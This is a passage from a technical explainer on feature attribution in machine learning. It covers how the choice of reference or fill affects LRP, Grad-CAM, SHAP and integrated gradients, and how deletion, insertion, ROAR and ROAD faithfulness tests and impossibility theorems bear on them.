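LRP and Grad-CAM avoid missingness bias because they never run the model on a filled input, but they can still have the blind spot. Suppose a hidden unit detects the absence of pressure by computing $\max(0, 1 - x)$, where the pressure $x$ runs from 0 to 1. For a patient with no pressure, $x = 0$ and the unit outputs 1.

| Method | Reference | Score for the missing pressure |
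|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Zero pressure | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Normal pressure of 1 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | Zero signal | 0 |
| LRP, $z^B$ rule | Root point at a pressure of 1 | 1 |

The basic rule multiplies the weight by a pressure of 0, so it gives no credit to the reading that defines the disease. The $z^B$ rule also uses the distance between the reading and its highest possible value. Higher pressure would have switched the unit off, so the rule gives the low reading full credit.

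With Grad-CAM, the result depends on how the network represents the missing signal. If one channel becomes active when pressure is missing, the heatmap can highlight where it is missing. Suppose instead that a single channel $A$ detects normal pressure waves and the score for the disease is $5 - 4A$. A healthy recording with $A = 1$ scores 1, and a diseased recording with $A = 0$ scores 5. Grad-CAM gives both recordings a blank heatmap, because it multiplies the gradient by an activation of zero for the diseased one and sets the negative product to zero for the healthy one.

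Grad-CAM variants such as Ablation-CAM run part of the network after setting activations to zero, so they could have a hidden-layer version of missingness bias. The bright borders that Balasubramanian and Feizi observed show that a patch of zeros inside a network can activate later filters, just as a black square in a photograph can.

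## Can faithfulness tests choose the right reference?

If no replacement is neutral, one could try several and keep whichever produces the best explanations. This requires a way to measure how good an explanation is. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model does with the input. The usual test is to remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output falls.

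### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests together with RISE. The deletion test removes pixels in steps, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the class probability after each step. The deletion score is the area under this probability curve, and a low score is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from an image without its detail and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

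Neither test compares the heatmap with regions marked by people, which the classifier may not rely on. In the insertion test, restoring pixels onto a plain canvas can create sharp edges that mislead the classifier. For example, it might classify an oval patch of restored pixels as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids such edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often identify what was in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail.

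They reported these scores on ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE did best in every column, though its lead over LIME in the VGG16 deletion test was only slightly larger than the standard deviation between RISE's runs (0.0034 against 0.0025). RISE also used more computation, with 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 compared with LIME's 1,000 altered images. The deletion test may also have favored RISE, because both set pixels to zero. But this can't be the whole explanation, because RISE's lead over LIME was larger in the insertion tests, which use a blur.

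### The test has its own reference

Removing a pixel in a test requires a reference value, just as it does in an explanation. Take the earlier linear model, $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2$, which outputs 12 for patches of brightness 4 and 2. With a reference of 0, the patches score 4 and 6, but with a reference of 2, they score 2 and 0, which reverses their ranking.

*Back to the Baseline* defines the deletion score as the sum of the outputs after each removal. For these two rankings, the scores are:

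| Fill used by the test | Ranking from reference 0 | Ranking from reference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 2 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Lower is better, so each fill favours the ranking that used the same value as its reference.

The same is true of any linear model. If the test replaces feature $i$ with $r_i$, the output falls by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. A feature removed at the first of $d$ steps is missing from all $d$ outputs in the sum, the next from $d-1$ of them, and so on. Writing $u_k$ for the feature removed at step $k$, the deletion score is

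$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\,w_{u_k}(x_{u_k} - r_{u_k})$$

This is lowest when the largest falls come first, which is the order given by the model's attributions relative to $r$. *Back to the Baseline* proves this for a zero fill, where RISE, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give the best possible order. RISE's offset doesn't change the order because it is the same for every pixel.

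The paper also considers a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The expected change in the output is then $w_i/2$, whatever the pixel's original value, so the best order depends only on the weights, which plain gradients measure. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so choosing the largest weights first gives the highest deletion score, not the lowest as the paper concludes. Plain gradients would be best if the noise darkened the pixels instead. It is still true that changing the fill changes which method scores best, even for a linear model.

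### Rankings on trained networks

*Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 attribution methods on a trained ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills. The fills included fixed colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The methods' deletion rankings changed greatly from one fill to another, and were similarly unstable on a vision transformer. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore look for a fill that favours it.

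On the ResNet-50, insertion rankings were much more stable. To find out why, the researchers measured how far each altered image was from the training data. They used the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to it.

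An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill, so it gives higher scores to methods that quickly restore enough of the photograph for the network to work normally. This may be why the rankings agree across fills, and it makes their agreement weak evidence of faithfulness. Insertion rankings were also less stable on the vision transformer.

Other tests don't settle which reference is right. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 attribution methods using 20 metrics, including deletion and insertion. In 78% of the combinations of image model and dataset, the faithfulness metrics agreed on KernelSHAP's rank significantly better than random rankings would. The figure was 56% for both LIME and Grad-CAM, and 22% for LRP. The comparison didn't include RISE.

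Even when metrics agree, they may share a fault. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) lists 13 metrics, 11 of which mask parts of the input. The paper limits its own deletion test to 15% of the pixels so that the altered images stay closer to the training data. This reduces the distortion, but the deleted pixels must still be replaced with something.

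### Combining deletion from both ends

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to make the score less dependent on the fill. They built 40 versions of the deletion test by combining five fills, four patch counts and two differently trained ResNet-50s. The fills were the mean colour, pieces of random training images, colours drawn from the image itself, simple inpainting, and inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic images. They ranked five attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs.

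Removing the highest-scoring patches first produced 17 different rankings of the methods across the 40 versions. For example, when pieces of training images filled the gaps, integrated gradients ranked first, LRP second and plain gradients last. When the diffusion model filled them, LRP ranked first and integrated gradients last. Removing the lowest-scoring patches first, where a good method should keep the output high for as long as possible, produced 23 different rankings.

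Blücher and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to how well the model copes with random removal. Let $R$ be the average class probability as patches disappear in random order, $M$ the average when the most important go first, and $L$ the average when the least important go first. If the fill does little damage, $R$ might be 0.8. A method can then improve on random by up to 0.8 in the first test but by only 0.2 in the second. A harsher fill reverses this. They therefore add the two improvements:

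$$(R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

The random average cancels, and the highest possible score is 1 for every fill. This measure, called the symmetric relevance gain, reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions fell from 0.011 for the first test alone to 0.0005.

The combined score still doesn't entirely remove the dependence, as the two-patch example shows. If we use sums instead of averages, the ranking from reference 0 has $M = 8$ and $L = 10$ with a fill of 0, so it scores 2, while the other ranking scores −2. With a fill of 2, the two scores swap.

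Blücher and colleagues also checked what happens when an explanation uses the same fill as the test. They computed Shapley values for 25 patches with four fills and tested each explanation with all four. The table shows how much worse each explanation did than the one whose fill matched the test.

| Fill used by the test | Mean colour | Training images | Colours from the image | Simple inpainting |
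|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training images | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colours from the image | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

The matching fill won three times and came a close second once. Blücher and colleagues find these results reassuring, because even Shapley values with a mismatched fill beat the other methods. When the test used simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the mean colour, compared with 0.35 for LRP. So the test can apparently show that Shapley values order the patches better than LRP does, but it can't show which fill they should use, because the fill that matches the test nearly always scores best.

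*Back to the Baseline* later tested the combined score with 12 attribution methods and ten fills, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. The paper attributes the difference to overly mild fills in the earlier study. That may be only part of the reason, because one of those fills, pieces of training images, had made the model's confidence fall steeply. Ranking 12 methods instead of five also gives them more chances to change places.

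### What would a good fill do?

*Back to the Baseline* proposes that a fill should remove information, measured by how far the model's raw class scores fall, and keep the altered image close to the training data. None of the commonly used fills did both. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. Most of the fills weren't neutral either, since the ResNet-50 assigned a class with high confidence to an image made entirely of fill.

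Inpainting by a diffusion model keeps images realistic but can put back the evidence that the deletion test removes. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the test removes the snow first, and the diffusion model paints in more snow. When the test later removes the dog, the model may replace it with snow too. In another example, a random heatmap and a structured one led to almost the same reconstructed image, so both would get similar deletion scores.

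The paper's alternative is to search for an image that is empty from the network's point of view. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase. The method fixes the strengths $r$ at their averages over the dataset and adjusts the phases $\varphi$ until the input to the network's last layer is as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

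Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer. If the search succeeds, only the last layer's biases determine the class scores. This reference resembles Grad-CAM's zero activation, except that the search looks for an actual image that produces the zeros. The resulting images differed greatly across nine models, so a fill that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

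This fill balanced the two requirements better than existing fills. However, the search directly minimises the features that determine the class scores, so the complete fill image predictably does well on the first measure. Most steps of a deletion test use only parts of that image, mixed with the original photograph. A better balance also doesn't show that the rankings produced with this fill are correct.

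Papers also disagree on what a good fill should do to the model's output. Blücher and colleagues consider a fill reliable if the model stays confident in the original class after the fill replaces random patches, and the diffusion model did best by that measure. *Back to the Baseline* instead treats a drop in the class scores as good, because it shows that the fill removed information. A fill that leaves clues behind can therefore score well on the first measure but poorly on the second.

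### Retraining the model instead

Another approach is to train a new model on altered images so that they are no longer unusual. Hooker et al. (2019) did this in a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It replaces the highest-scoring pixels throughout the dataset with a constant colour, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. It repeats this with larger shares of the pixels. If the removed pixels were the informative ones, the new models should do badly.

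Gevaert and colleagues object that ROAR measures the information in the data instead of how the original model used it. Retraining a lender's model without age has the same problem. In the example with two identical columns, the retrained model could switch to the second column and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give no credit to the correct attribution of 2 to the first column and 0 to the second.

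Even after retraining, the outline of the filled areas can reveal the class, as with the dog's silhouette in the earlier example. Rong et al. (2022) tried to reduce this leak with a test called ROAD (Remove and Debias), which replaces each removed pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours so that the mask's outline is harder to see. ROAD takes much less compute because it needs no retraining, but its result again depends on a particular way of filling in the removed pixels.

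Some tests avoid fills by building data in which the important region is known. Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained models to recognise either the object or the scene. An attribution method should give the object less importance for the scene model than for the object model. Gevaert and colleagues call this a relative form of ground truth, and note that the test won't work with an arbitrary dataset and model. It can show that a heatmap highlights the wrong region, but not what score each pixel should have.

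### When attributions do no better than guessing

The tests so far measure whether removing high-scoring features changes the output. Users often want to know something else, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that users can't reliably answer such questions from some attributions, whichever of the usual references the attributions use.

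The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

With only one feature, completeness already determines the score, which is the output at the input minus the output at the reference. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0:

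| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of a slight increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(3x,\ 2-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| $\min(2x,\ 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $\min(x,\ 1-x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond differently when the feature increases. The last has an attribution of zero, although its output depends on the feature. The attributions are correct as comparisons with the baseline, but they don't show what happens near the input.

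Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any number of features. Whatever the model does near the input, and whatever score one picks for a feature, some model combines the two. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether changing the feature affects the output. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of correctly answering "yes" across all models where it does, and specificity the lowest probability of correctly answering "no" across all models where it doesn't. Then

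$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no way of interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better balance than guessing. The same applies to deciding whether to raise or lower a feature.

The theorem has two conditions. The possible models must include sufficiently flexible piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent, and the reference must include values outside the range the user is asking about. A baseline very close to the input may not meet the second condition, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Similarly, SHAP with a local background behaved like a gradient in Higgs and colleagues' weather example, and plain gradients correctly answer the user's question for a sufficiently small change.

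This is a worst-case result, so real models could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients and LIME did much better, but on images every method was close to guessing. This version of LIME sampled inputs close to the original instead of replacing features with a fill, so its success is weak evidence about the usual image version.

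Of the five methods, the theorem covers only SHAP, because the other four don't generally satisfy its definition of completeness. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make those four reliable for these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues mention RISE among several methods that have worked well in experiments but lack a mathematical account of when they can be trusted.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Liu et al. (2021) interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that a value near zero can't support this conclusion without further assumptions about the model.

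### Asking the model directly

For a specific question, one can simply change the feature and run the model again. To check whether a feature matters within a certain range, Bilodeau and colleagues draw random values from that range and look for a change in the output. If changing the feature never affects the output, the test never reports an effect, so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity depends on how abruptly the output can change. If a change of one unit in the feature can move the output by at most $L$, the range has width $\delta$, and the effect to be detected is at least $\varepsilon$, then $n$ runs give a sensitivity of

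$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for many models, and fewer than KernelSHAP needed for one explanation in Hwang and colleagues' credit experiment.

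Querying a model directly still requires choices. For example, someone checking how income affects a loan decision has to decide how much to change income and which related columns to change with it.
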